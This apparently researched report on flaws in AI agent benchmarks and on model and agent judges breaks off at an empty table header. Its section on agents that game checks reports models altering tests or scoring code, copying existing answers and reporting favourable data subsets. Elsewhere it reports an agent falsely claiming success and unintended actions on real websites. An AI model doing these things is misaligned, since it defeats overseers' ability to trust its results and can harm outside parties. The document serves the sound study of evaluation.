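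The team applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, all open source. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, so at least four had both. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design.

The largest error was in SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark on which an agent could score 100% without completing any task, because it could alter the tests. Other benchmarks tested too little. KernelBench asks models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. It ran each kernel on random numbers and compared the output with that of a correct program. But the inputs always had the same size and memory layout, so a kernel that failed on other inputs could still pass. Some tasks also had nearly the same output whatever the input. One asked for the average of a list after rescaling it to add up to 1, which depends only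 on the list's length. Zhu and colleagues added more varied tests and found that the original ones had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They tested only kernels from one earlier project, so the error may differ for other models.

The team also found and fixed problems in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. Zhu had led the benchmark's development. For one type of attack, the check looked for a command in the database's log but didn't confirm that the command had run. Fixing this and other problems reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

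Faulty reference answers can make a ranking much less certain. BIRD tests whether agents can turn ordinary questions into database queries, and reviewers found that 11.65% of a sample of its reference queries were wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate the true success rate from the reported rate p and the share of wrong references e:

estimated success rate = e + (1 − 2e) × p

For the leading system, with a reported score of 74.9%, the formula gives 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749, or about 69%. After also allowing for sampling error, they calculate that the leader's true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. The formula is too simple because it assumes that every wrong reference reverses the verdict. An agent can give an incorrect answer that also differs from an incorrect reference, and the verdict is then still correct.

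A benchmark can do well on the checklist and still be flawed. SWE-bench Verified satisfied all ten items on task validity, including one on whether agents could solve the tasks. Seven months later, OpenAI published the audit that found at least 82 faulty problems. The assessors had judged the tasks solvable because each came with a working human fix. But a fix doesn't show that someone could work out from the issue what the tests required.

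### Agents that game the check

An agent can also exploit a weak check. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley showed that an agent could score highly on eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. The team did this deliberately, but models sometimes find such shortcuts on their own.

In November 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected several examples of models cheating on evaluations. METR had seen models change tests or scoring code, and find existing answers to their tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents had searched a project's history for information about its later code. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmark answers are available, models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to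 solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, even when the model broke no stated rule. Whether the model understood what the evaluator wanted matters for judging its behaviour, but it doesn't affect the score's accuracy. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that takes a shortcut.

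In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour when they asked agents to improve machine-learning models for scientific research. In a pilot study, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. For example, some reported results only for a favourable part of the test data or changed how the score was calculated. The original software often lacked clear instructions and fixed test sets, so the agents may not always have intended to cheat.

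For the main study, the researchers cleaned up the tasks and withheld the test data. One agent did the work, a second calculated the score, and a third looked for misconduct. The third agent flagged none of the runs on 25 tasks. This result is more credible because auditing agents from three model families had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot. They could still have missed an unfamiliar method of cheating. Because the team changed several things at once, the study can't show which safeguard helped most.

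### Tests on live websites

Programmatic checks can also break when they depend on real websites, because the owners can change the sites at any time. By 2025, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which tests how agents use ordinary computer programs. Some checks looked for a page element that no longer existed, so an agent could do the task correctly and still fail. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

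Agents can also affect people outside the test. GAIA excludes tasks that involve posting comments, uploading files or booking meetings, partly to avoid spamming real sites. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

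Under such a restriction, a developer cannot run GAIA in its usual form, because many questions require the agent to search the web. Copied websites like WebArena's are a safer alternative that stays the same between tests and makes it easier to keep the agent from finding the answers. But they leave out some difficulties of the real web, such as unexpected changes and the puzzles that sites use to block bots. A high score on copied sites is therefore weaker evidence that an agent will work on real ones.

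### Repairs and replacements in 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but labels it "Flawed", and uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own systems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it soon had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them under human supervision and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation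 on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests explain part of this, since they let incomplete work pass. The engineers reported weak tests in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found them in only 4.1%. Copying may also have helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from projects' histories. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported the problems to the benchmark's developers but received no reply.

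τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, makes the conversations more realistic. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes its new telecom tasks, in which both the customer and the agent can use tools, much as they would when solving a technical problem together. These tasks test a wider range of skills, but adding them doesn't by itself correct the scoring of refusals in the old ones.

GAIA's small size has become more of a problem as the best agents' scores have moved closer together. In October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues reported a top score of 64.8% on its 165 public questions, with 64.2% in second place. The difference is a single question, so one faulty reference answer could have changed the order. The leading agent cost $666 to run, and the runner-up cost $122.

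OpenAI now wants experienced software developers to write new benchmarks instead of adapting old issues and tests. This should produce fairer tasks, but it gives up the free human work that made SWE-bench possible. At FrontierCode's rate of more than 40 hours per task, replacing SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems would take more than 20,000 hours.

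## Can a model or another agent judge an agent's whole run?

Programmatic checks need a rule for every task, and a rule can reject good work that its author didn't foresee. A language model can judge whether the agent succeeded without such a rule, by reading the request and the record of the run. But the model may misread the record, accept an agent's false account of its work, or lack the evidence to decide. A judge that is itself an agent can look for the missing evidence.

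### Model judges that read a record

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared automatic verdicts with expert ones on 1,302 recorded runs. The runs came from agents based on four models, which attempted tasks from five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and recorded whether the agent in each run had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself without making progress. A second expert also labelled some of the runs, and the two experts agreed about success on 89.3% of them.

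The team tested 12 model judges. Most of them received the request, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final web page, either as a screenshot or as a text outline of its contents. The team also tested the benchmarks' own rules. These are the results for the rules and for the model judge with the highest precision:

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
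| GPT-4o as a judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |

The experts agreed with 83.8% of the rules' passes and about 70% of GPT-4o's, so the rules had better precision. GPT-4o had better recall, recognising 83.1% of the successes, while the rules missed nearly half of them. One WebArena task, for example, was to name the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence.

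### What the errors do to a leaderboard

False passes raise an agent's score and false failures lower it. The net effect follows from precision and recall:

reported success rate = true success rate × recall / precision

If agents succeed on 40 of 100 tasks, then with the figures above, the rules would mark about 27 runs as successful (40 × 0.559 / 0.838) and GPT-4o would mark about 48 (40 × 0.831 / 0.698).

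If an evaluator inflated or deflated every agent's score by the same proportion, the ranking would still be right. On WebArena the proportions varied a lot:

| Agent's model | Success rate according to experts | According to GPT-4o | According to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

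The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic methods put Qwen ahead. The percentages imply that each agent attempted 78 tasks, so Qwen's lead under the rules is only three tasks and could easily be chance. The model judge made a larger error, crediting Qwen with 41 successes when the experts counted 26. Someone who saw only the automatic scores might have taken their agreement as confirmation, even though the rules undercounted GPT-4o's successes and the judge overcounted Qwen's.

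A model judge's errors sometimes cancel out when it compares two versions of an agent. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) used a model judge to compare a web agent with and without a memory system. The judge estimated the benefit of the memory at 15.52 percentage points, and three people who rescored a sample of the runs estimated it at 15.53. A match this close is partly luck, because the sample had only 50 runs per version. But the judge slightly underestimated both versions by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changed.

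The best measure of a judge depends on its purpose. Lù and colleagues emphasise precision because developers also use judges to select runs for training, where each false pass teaches the agent to repeat a failure. Precision is much less useful for choosing a judge to rank agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 smartphone runs that people had labelled. They then checked which measures of a judge's quality predicted how closely its ranking of agents would match the human one. Precision had a correlation of 0.00 with ranking quality, compared with 0.90 for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

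F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge can achieve high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, but it would then underrate any agent whose successes are harder to recognise.

The most accurate judge in that study agreed with the human labels on 90.9% of runs. It was Gemini 3 Flash, shown 48 screenshots spread evenly across the run, and it did better than more elaborate methods from existing benchmarks. Some newer judges have reportedly done even better. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three people checked 480 runs that a judge had accepted across 16 computer applications. They found 475 complete successes, five partial ones and no failures. Results vary so much between settings that a developer can't assume a judge will be as accurate on a new kind of task.

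### How a judge gets a run wrong

Some of the judges' mistakes in AgentRewardBench came from misreading the record of a run. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal, even though the record showed no purchase.

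Judges also accepted what agents wrote about their own work. One agent failed several times to filter a list, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another opened the second item in the first row of a shop page instead of the one in the second row. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the item was in the second row, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted this.

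Side effects were even harder to detect. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. A developer using it to find runs like the one with the wrong credit card would have to read more than a dozen false alarms for each real problem.

Better procedures can prevent some of these mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, a judge that writes its criteria before seeing the run so that it can't fit them to what the agent did. For each criterion, it picks the most relevant screenshots instead of reading all of them at once or only the last few. It scores the run with and without the screenshots to expose claims that the images don't support, and separately searches for actions the user didn't ask for.

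The Universal Verifier also gives separate scores for the agent's conduct and the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page because it has no password can get full marks for conduct, even though the user doesn't get the product. Rosset and colleagues report that the verifier wrongly passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for one older judge and at least 45% for another. They credit the lower rates to the verifier's design, though it also used a newer model than the original versions of those judges.

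However a judge reads the record of a run, it can't recover evidence that the record doesn't contain. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 runs on ordinary computer software. Hard-coded checks agreed with the human verdicts on 113 runs, while a model judge using the same checklist agreed on only 95. For example, the judge saw only part of the text in a terminal window and had to infer the rest, while the checks could read the application's final state directly.

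*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing evidence. The record of the run may omit facts about the agent's surroundings, such as the contents of a file or the result of running some code. The judge may also lack outside knowledge, such as whether a dose in a medical report matches the current prescribing information. A more capable model may know the correct dose, but it can't tell from an incomplete record whether a file exists.

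### What makes a judge an agent

The survey represents an ordinary model judge as a function that turns the work x and the supplied context C into a verdict ŷ:

ŷ = J(x, C)

An agent judge repeats a loop of checking, observing and updating before it reaches a verdict:

1. **Check:** the judge chooses an action aₜ based on what it knows so far, sₜ.
2. **Observe:** the action returns a result, oₜ = Ω(aₜ).
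3. **Update:** the judge adds the result to what it knows, sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).
4. **Decide:** after the last check, it gives a verdict based on everything it has found, ŷ = g(s_T).

In the rebooking example, the judge starts with the traveller's request and the airline agent's message that she is booked on the 9.40 flight. The loop might then go like this:

| Check | Result | What the judge adds to its findings |
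|---|---|---|
| Open the reservation | Wednesday, 9.40 flight | The agent made the change |
| Look up the arrival time | 2.05 p.m. | She lands before 6 p.m. |
| Open the payment record | €45, charged to a different card | The price is acceptable, but the card is wrong |
| Search the conversation for the new card | No mention | She didn't approve the change of card |

The judge fails the run even though the agent's closing message was true. The last check depends on the one before it, because the judge only needed to look for the traveller's approval after it had found the wrong card. Other agent judges follow a fixed list of checks, which the survey's definition also allows.

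The definition of "agent judge" includes some judges that only read text. A judge qualifies if it reconsiders its verdict after reading another judge's reasons, as those on Auto-Arena's committee did. Models that score the same answer independently and then vote don't qualify, because none of them uses the others' findings. The term is therefore a poor guide to whether an evaluator inspected the actual result.

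### Agent-as-a-Judge and DevAI

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao et al., 2024) introduced the idea of using one agent to judge another and tested it on coding agents. Its benchmark, DevAI, has 55 tasks in building small AI programs, with 365 requirements in total. One task asks for a script that hides text in images. The agent must set up the script in a particular file, save high-resolution images in a particular folder, and create images that contain the word "FUTURE". The requirements depend on one another, since an agent can't produce the images without a working script.

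Three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task. Three expert evaluators then decided separately whether each agent had met each requirement. Pairs of evaluators disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the items, partly because they missed small but serious errors in the code and partly because they resolved ambiguities differently. The evaluators then discussed their verdicts until they agreed, and their consensus became the standard for the automatic judges.

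The agent judge maps the files in a project, finds those relevant to a requirement, reads them, and retrieves useful parts of the agent's log. A language model then decides whether the agent met the requirement. Zhuge and colleagues tested these steps on OpenHands' work. With only the language model's decision, the judge matched the consensus on 65% of requirements. Adding the map of the project raised this to 76%, reading files to 82%, and finding the relevant files to 90%. Retrieving parts of the log didn't help further on OpenHands, though it did for the other two agents.

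The researchers also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts and a module for planning its checks, but left both out of the final version. The planning was unstable, and the memory made the judge worse because one wrong verdict could lead to others.

This is how often each kind of judge matched the consensus when the automatic judges also had the agents' logs:

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands | Average |
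|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent judge | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| Model judge | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| One human evaluator, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Majority vote of the three evaluators | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Rejecting every requirement | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 63.4% |

The last row follows from the consensus, in which the agents met only 22%, 45% and 43% of the requirements. A rule that marked every requirement as unmet would have matched the consensus 63% of the time. The model judge's 70% is therefore a poor result, and on MetaGPT's work the judge did worse than the rule.

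The agent judge did slightly better than the average human evaluator, but not as well as the best of the three, who averaged 91.2%. The comparison probably favours the human evaluators, because the consensus came from a discussion in which they could defend their original verdicts. But the agent judge had logs that the researchers had collected carefully by hand, and they say such logs are rarely available in practice. Without the logs, the agent judge averaged 87.6%.

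These results come from three evaluators and from agents that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The projects usually had no more than a few hundred lines of code, so finding the right file was easier than in a large program.

### What the agent judge saved

The evaluators spent 86.5 hours on the work. At $15 an hour, that would cost $1,297.50, compared with $30.58 for the agent judge:

1 − 30.58 / 1,297.50 = 97.6%

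The human work therefore cost about 42 times as much as the agent judge. But Zhuge and colleagues assumed a minimum wage of $15 an hour, and few AI experts would work for that. At $50 an hour, the human evaluation would cost $4,325, or 141 times as much.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction. The 86.5 hours covered three separate evaluations and a long discussion, which produced a more reliable result than the agent judge. The agent judge performed about as well as a single evaluator, and the separate evaluations took 58 hours, or about 19 hours per person. One evaluator would have cost $290 at $15 an hour and $967 at $50, so the saving for work of similar quality is 9-fold to 32-fold.

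Neither figure includes the human work of writing the 365 requirements. Running the three coding agents also cost about $632, far more than the automatic judging.

The model judge cost $29.63, almost the same as the agent judge, because it read a lot of irrelevant material that the agent judge skipped. It took 11 minutes, while the agent judge took 118.

### When gathering evidence helps

Agent judges were not always better in later comparisons. You et al. compared five agent judges with three models trained to reason before judging, using three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, which has pairs of answers to difficult questions, the best agent judge scored 66.7% and the best reasoning-trained model scored 67.7%. Three of the five agent judges scored between 44.8% and 51.1%, about the same as random guessing. The agent judge TIR-Judge scored highest on the other two benchmarks.

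These benchmarks are a weak test of agent judges because each item is a fixed pair of replies. A judge can run code or look up a fact, but there is no booking system or project folder to inspect. The judges also used different underlying models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of gathering evidence.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by having the same model judge the same runs with and without tools. The 516 runs involved web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then inspect. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

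The benefit of tools depended on how much the record left out. For GPT-5 mini, they added 31 points on presentation slides but less than 2 on one set of database tasks. A stronger model also made up for much of the missing evidence. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools. Longer reasoning had mixed results for GPT-5 mini, which scored 72.4, 76.0 and 73.8 at the low, medium and high settings.

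Shi and colleagues chose tasks that suited this kind of checking and removed those whose final state wasn't reproducible. An evaluator can't always recreate what an agent saw on a live website, and replaying a real purchase would buy the item again.

Model judges have particular trouble when they have neither a reference answer nor a way to check the result. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on sequences of tool calls that other models had written for 3,808 business tasks. The judges read the request, the list of available tools and the proposed calls, but couldn't run anything. They gave each sequence 0, 0.5 or 1 for its choice of tools, the form of its inputs, the order of the calls, and whether it covered the whole request.

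A program with access to the correct sequence gave its own scores, and the researchers measured how close the judges came:

alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |program's score − judge's score|)

On the hardest requests, which had the same solutions as the easy ones but vaguer wording, alignment without a reference answer was mostly between 77% and 82%. A judge that gives 0.5 when the program gives 1 gets half credit, so alignment isn't the share of correct verdicts. Verma and colleagues calculate that a judge whose scores were unrelated to the program's would get 50%.

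Larger judges did little better than smaller ones, but this is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest for a fixed ceiling that a more capable model can't overcome. Alignment ranged from 69% to 85% depending on which model had written the calls. The instructions also told judges to give full marks by default. Changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models' calls, but by no more than 1 point for the others. The program used as the standard was also imperfect. In a sample, it agreed with a human annotator on 92.7% of scores, and it sometimes penalized extra inputs that the annotator considered harmless.

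Combining the six judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Giving judges a reference answer improved some of them but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment by 3.9 points, mainly because Gemini penalized calls made in a different but equally good order. On medium and hard tasks, Gemini did no worse with a reference from an unrelated task than with the correct one. It may have become stricter whenever it saw a reference. Verma and colleagues instead attribute the result to over-reliance on the reference, but a judge that relied on a wrong answer should have done much worse.

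### Generating the evaluation itself

A judge still needs criteria. In DevAI, people wrote all 365 requirements that the agent judge applied. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried to automate writing the criteria too. Their system, EvalAgent, comes from Amazon Web Services and builds on the coding assistant Claude Code. It reads an agent's source code and some recorded runs, chooses what to measure, and writes a program to measure it. It can also generate test cases and report the results. EvalAgent gives the assistant written guides on how to design an evaluation and a search tool for finding current documentation for the software it uses.

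The researchers tested it on 20 agents, from a trip planner to a medical document processor. For each agent, they requested one evaluation in general terms and one with specific goals, 40 in total. They counted an evaluation as usable if the program ran the first time and produced meaningful results, which excluded programs that gave every run a score of zero.

All of these methods used Claude Sonnet 4.5:

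| Method | Usable on the first run |
|---|---|
| A single prompt with the agent's code and runs | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Coding assistant with the agent's code only | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Coding assistant with the code and runs | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Coding assistant that also writes a plan first | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| EvalAgent | 26 of 40 (65%) |

The improvement from 17.5% to 65% compares EvalAgent with the weakest method. The coding assistant that saw only the agent's code reached 60%, two usable evaluations fewer than EvalAgent. Zhou and colleagues say the 60% is inflated because some of the assistant's evaluations ran on artificial test data instead of the agent's real behaviour. That explanation is puzzling, since their definition of a usable evaluation excludes such cases. The assistant that wrote a plan is a fairer comparison, because it worked in the same stages as EvalAgent but had no guides.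 Its share of usable evaluations was 30%, compared with EvalAgent's 65%.

The guides also changed what the evaluations measured. Without them, the assistant often just counted words. One of its programs scored travel plans by looking for 30 action verbs, so the sentence "the museum was closed" got the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. EvalAgent more often used a language model to assess meaning. Its programs were also shorter, averaging 289 lines, compared with 1,902 for the assistant that planned first.

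Nine of EvalAgent's 14 unusable evaluations lacked a function that a testing library expected, and the researchers estimate that fixing this would raise the success rate to 87.5%. When EvalAgent had no access to current documentation, its success rate fell to 20%.

A usable evaluation can still be wrong. Three experts preferred EvalAgent's plans and code to the planning assistant's in 79.5% of their comparisons, but neither that preference nor the 65% shows how often the resulting verdicts are correct.

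*SCALECUA* (2026) presents a system that generates computer tasks together with programs that check them. When experts reviewed 160 runs, they agreed with 82.5% of the programs' verdicts and disagreed with the other 28. That is a high error rate for a check that a developer might apply to thousands of runs.

Rosset and colleagues had an AI research agent design a judge from scratch and compared it with one their own expert had designed. The expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to reach a kappa of about 0.7 with human labels. The research agent took about a day but levelled off at around 0.55, because it made small, cautious changes and missed the larger ideas behind the expert's design. When the agent started from the expert's finished judge instead, it improved on that judge. The agent still relied on human-labelled runs to check whether each change had helped.

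### Judges that create test situations

Even a complete record can't show how an agent would handle a situation that never came up. If no customer loses their temper during a test, an airline won't learn how its agent deals with angry customers.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, deal with this by having the judge take part. They tested characters in a computer game about a family of five, using 32 criteria such as whether a character keeps promises or offers comfort. The judge plays one member of the family. It reads about the characters' relationships and recent conversations, decides what situation it needs, and creates it by talking and acting as any other character would. It might ask a relative to fetch a coffee, then watch whether the relative does so. If the evidence is unclear, it tries a different approach.

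The researchers compared it with two judges that could only study recordings of ordinary play, one of which could search the recordings for evidence. All three used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, and could answer "pass", "fail" or "insufficient evidence":

| Judge | Gave a pass or fail | Matched human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge with a recording | 56% | 33% |
| Agent judge that searches a recording | 54% | 40% |
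| Agent judge that takes part | 92% | 70% |

The judge that took part did better largely because it more often had evidence to judge. An answer of "insufficient evidence" counted as a mismatch, so the two judges with recordings lost marks whenever they gave it. When the judges did reach a verdict, accuracy was roughly 74% for the one that searched recordings and 76% for the one that took part, estimated by dividing the last column by the one before it. The difference in matches was greatest for conflicts, which rarely happened on their own. The participating judge matched 96% of the human labels for conflicts, compared with 17% for each of the others.

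It correctly identified 82% of the passes but only 60% of the failures, so a game designer who relied on it would miss many faults. It matched only a third of the labels on whether characters remembered earlier events.

When a judge takes part in the run, agents are harder to compare, because the judge adapts to each one and may give them tests of different difficulty. Taking part also creates risks outside a game. An airline could let a judge pose as an angry customer in a test copy of its booking system, but on the live system the same judge might cancel a real passenger's flight. You et al. recommend strict limits on what such judges can do, and a way to hand cases to a person when the judges can't settle them safely.

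## How well do model judges agree with people, and what biases do they show?

When a model judge and a person each pick the better of two chat replies, they agree about 85% of the time, slightly more often than two people do. This figure helped establish model judges as a substitute for human ones. However, it excludes comparisons that either side called a tie, and doesn't show whether the judge's errors favour particular models.

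### From raw agreement to kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement between two raters, pₒ, for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To calculate the chance level, multiply the two raters' shares for each verdict and add up the results.

Suppose a judge and a person compare 1,000 pairs of replies. Each prefers reply A half the time and reply B half the time, and they agree on 850 pairs:

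pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

κ = (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

The same 85% agreement means much less when one verdict is far more common than the other. If the judge and the person each mark 90% of an agent's runs as failures, they would agree by chance 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and kappa falls to 0.17.

### What the 85% leaves out

The 85% figure comes from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench. In it, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions, and GPT-4 judged the same answers. Both the people and GPT-4 could call a tie, and the researchers also counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

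With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people was close to 100% when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% when the two were nearly equal. Developers mostly want to compare models of similar quality, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

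Some of the disagreements may have been human mistakes. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People considered it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The explanation may have shown them something they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger test in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was only 0.511, even though the model's raw agreement with people was 84.9%. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by at least 33.8 points for every judge, and the researchers conclude that it greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad ones.

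Chance can't explain a gap that large. With three equally common verdicts (A, B and tie), the chance level is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap seems to come from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa appears to include them. If it does, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67% (0.511 × 2/3 + 1/3). The full set of figures for Gemini would then look like this, with the two published ones in bold:

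| | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | **84.9%** | about 0.70 |
| Ties included | about 67% | **0.511** |

Including the ties lowers raw agreement by about 17 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 16, so ties account for roughly half the gap. The split is approximate because it assumes a chance level of exactly one third. Results on RewardBench, a benchmark without ties, support this explanation. Gemini's raw agreement there was 95.6%, which should give a kappa of about 0.91 if chance is the only correction. The published kappa is 0.898.

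A kappa of 0.511 is also higher than the agreement between people in the 2023 study, who agreed with each other 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45. The two studies handled ties differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the low kappas are due more to MT-Bench than to the judges. Many of its comparisons are matters of taste, on which people disagree too. That would also explain why the best judge of 2026 did hardly better than GPT-4 had in 2023, when GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties included.

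### A good judge on one benchmark can be a poor one on another

The other two benchmarks in the 21-judge study test different skills. In *JudgeBench* (2024), which covers subjects such as maths and coding, the label on each pair depends on which answer is correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is the accepted choice and the other a rejected one. These are the kappas for six of the judges, with their ranks among the 21:

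| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13th) | 0.633 (8th) | 0.886 (2nd) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

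Llama 3.3 ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Its MT-Bench rank is uncertain because all the judges' kappas fell between 0.376 and 0.511. Judges next to each other in that ranking differed by less than 0.01 on average, while the sampling error for 2,391 comparisons is about ±0.03. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875, so that ranking is much more informative, at least near the top and bottom.

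The benchmarks also test different skills. MT-Bench has a judge predict which answer people will like, which it may be able to do from tone and layout alone, while JudgeBench has it work out which answer is right. GPT-4o scored only 56.6% in the original *JudgeBench* tests, even though its prompt had it write its own answer before judging. Norman and colleagues used a different procedure and got 66.7% for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Judges have improved far more at recognising correct answers than the MT-Bench results suggest.

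JudgeBench is probably the better guide for choosing a judge for an airline's agent, because questions such as whether a fare difference is under €50 have a right answer. A judge that is good at predicting which message a customer would prefer may still calculate the difference incorrectly.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if an answer's chance of winning depends on where it appears in the prompt. Testers can detect this by running every comparison twice, swapping the answers' positions the second time. An unbiased judge will then choose the first and second positions equally often, even if some answers are much better than others.

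Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to model judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so for only 23.8%, and favoured whichever answer came first in 75%. When the researchers swapped the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" in the prompt, that 75% fell to 11.2%, so much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Names also biased the models in SpyGame, which became more suspicious of players called Jack and Tom.

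Among the 21 newer judges, Norman and colleagues found position bias on MT-Bench ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They define it as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in position A, but the published values seem to be on a different scale. Qwen's verdict changed with the order of the answers in 18.9% of pairs. Ignoring ties, its bias by that definition could be at most 0.095, even if every change favoured the same position. The 0.192 is probably the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which would mean that Qwen chose one position about 60% of the time and the other about 40%.

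The table compares this bias with two other measures. Repeatability shows how closely a judge's verdicts match when it sees the same prompt again (1 is a perfect match), and the last two columns show how often swapping the answers changed the verdict:

| Judge | Repeatability on MT-Bench | Position bias on MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
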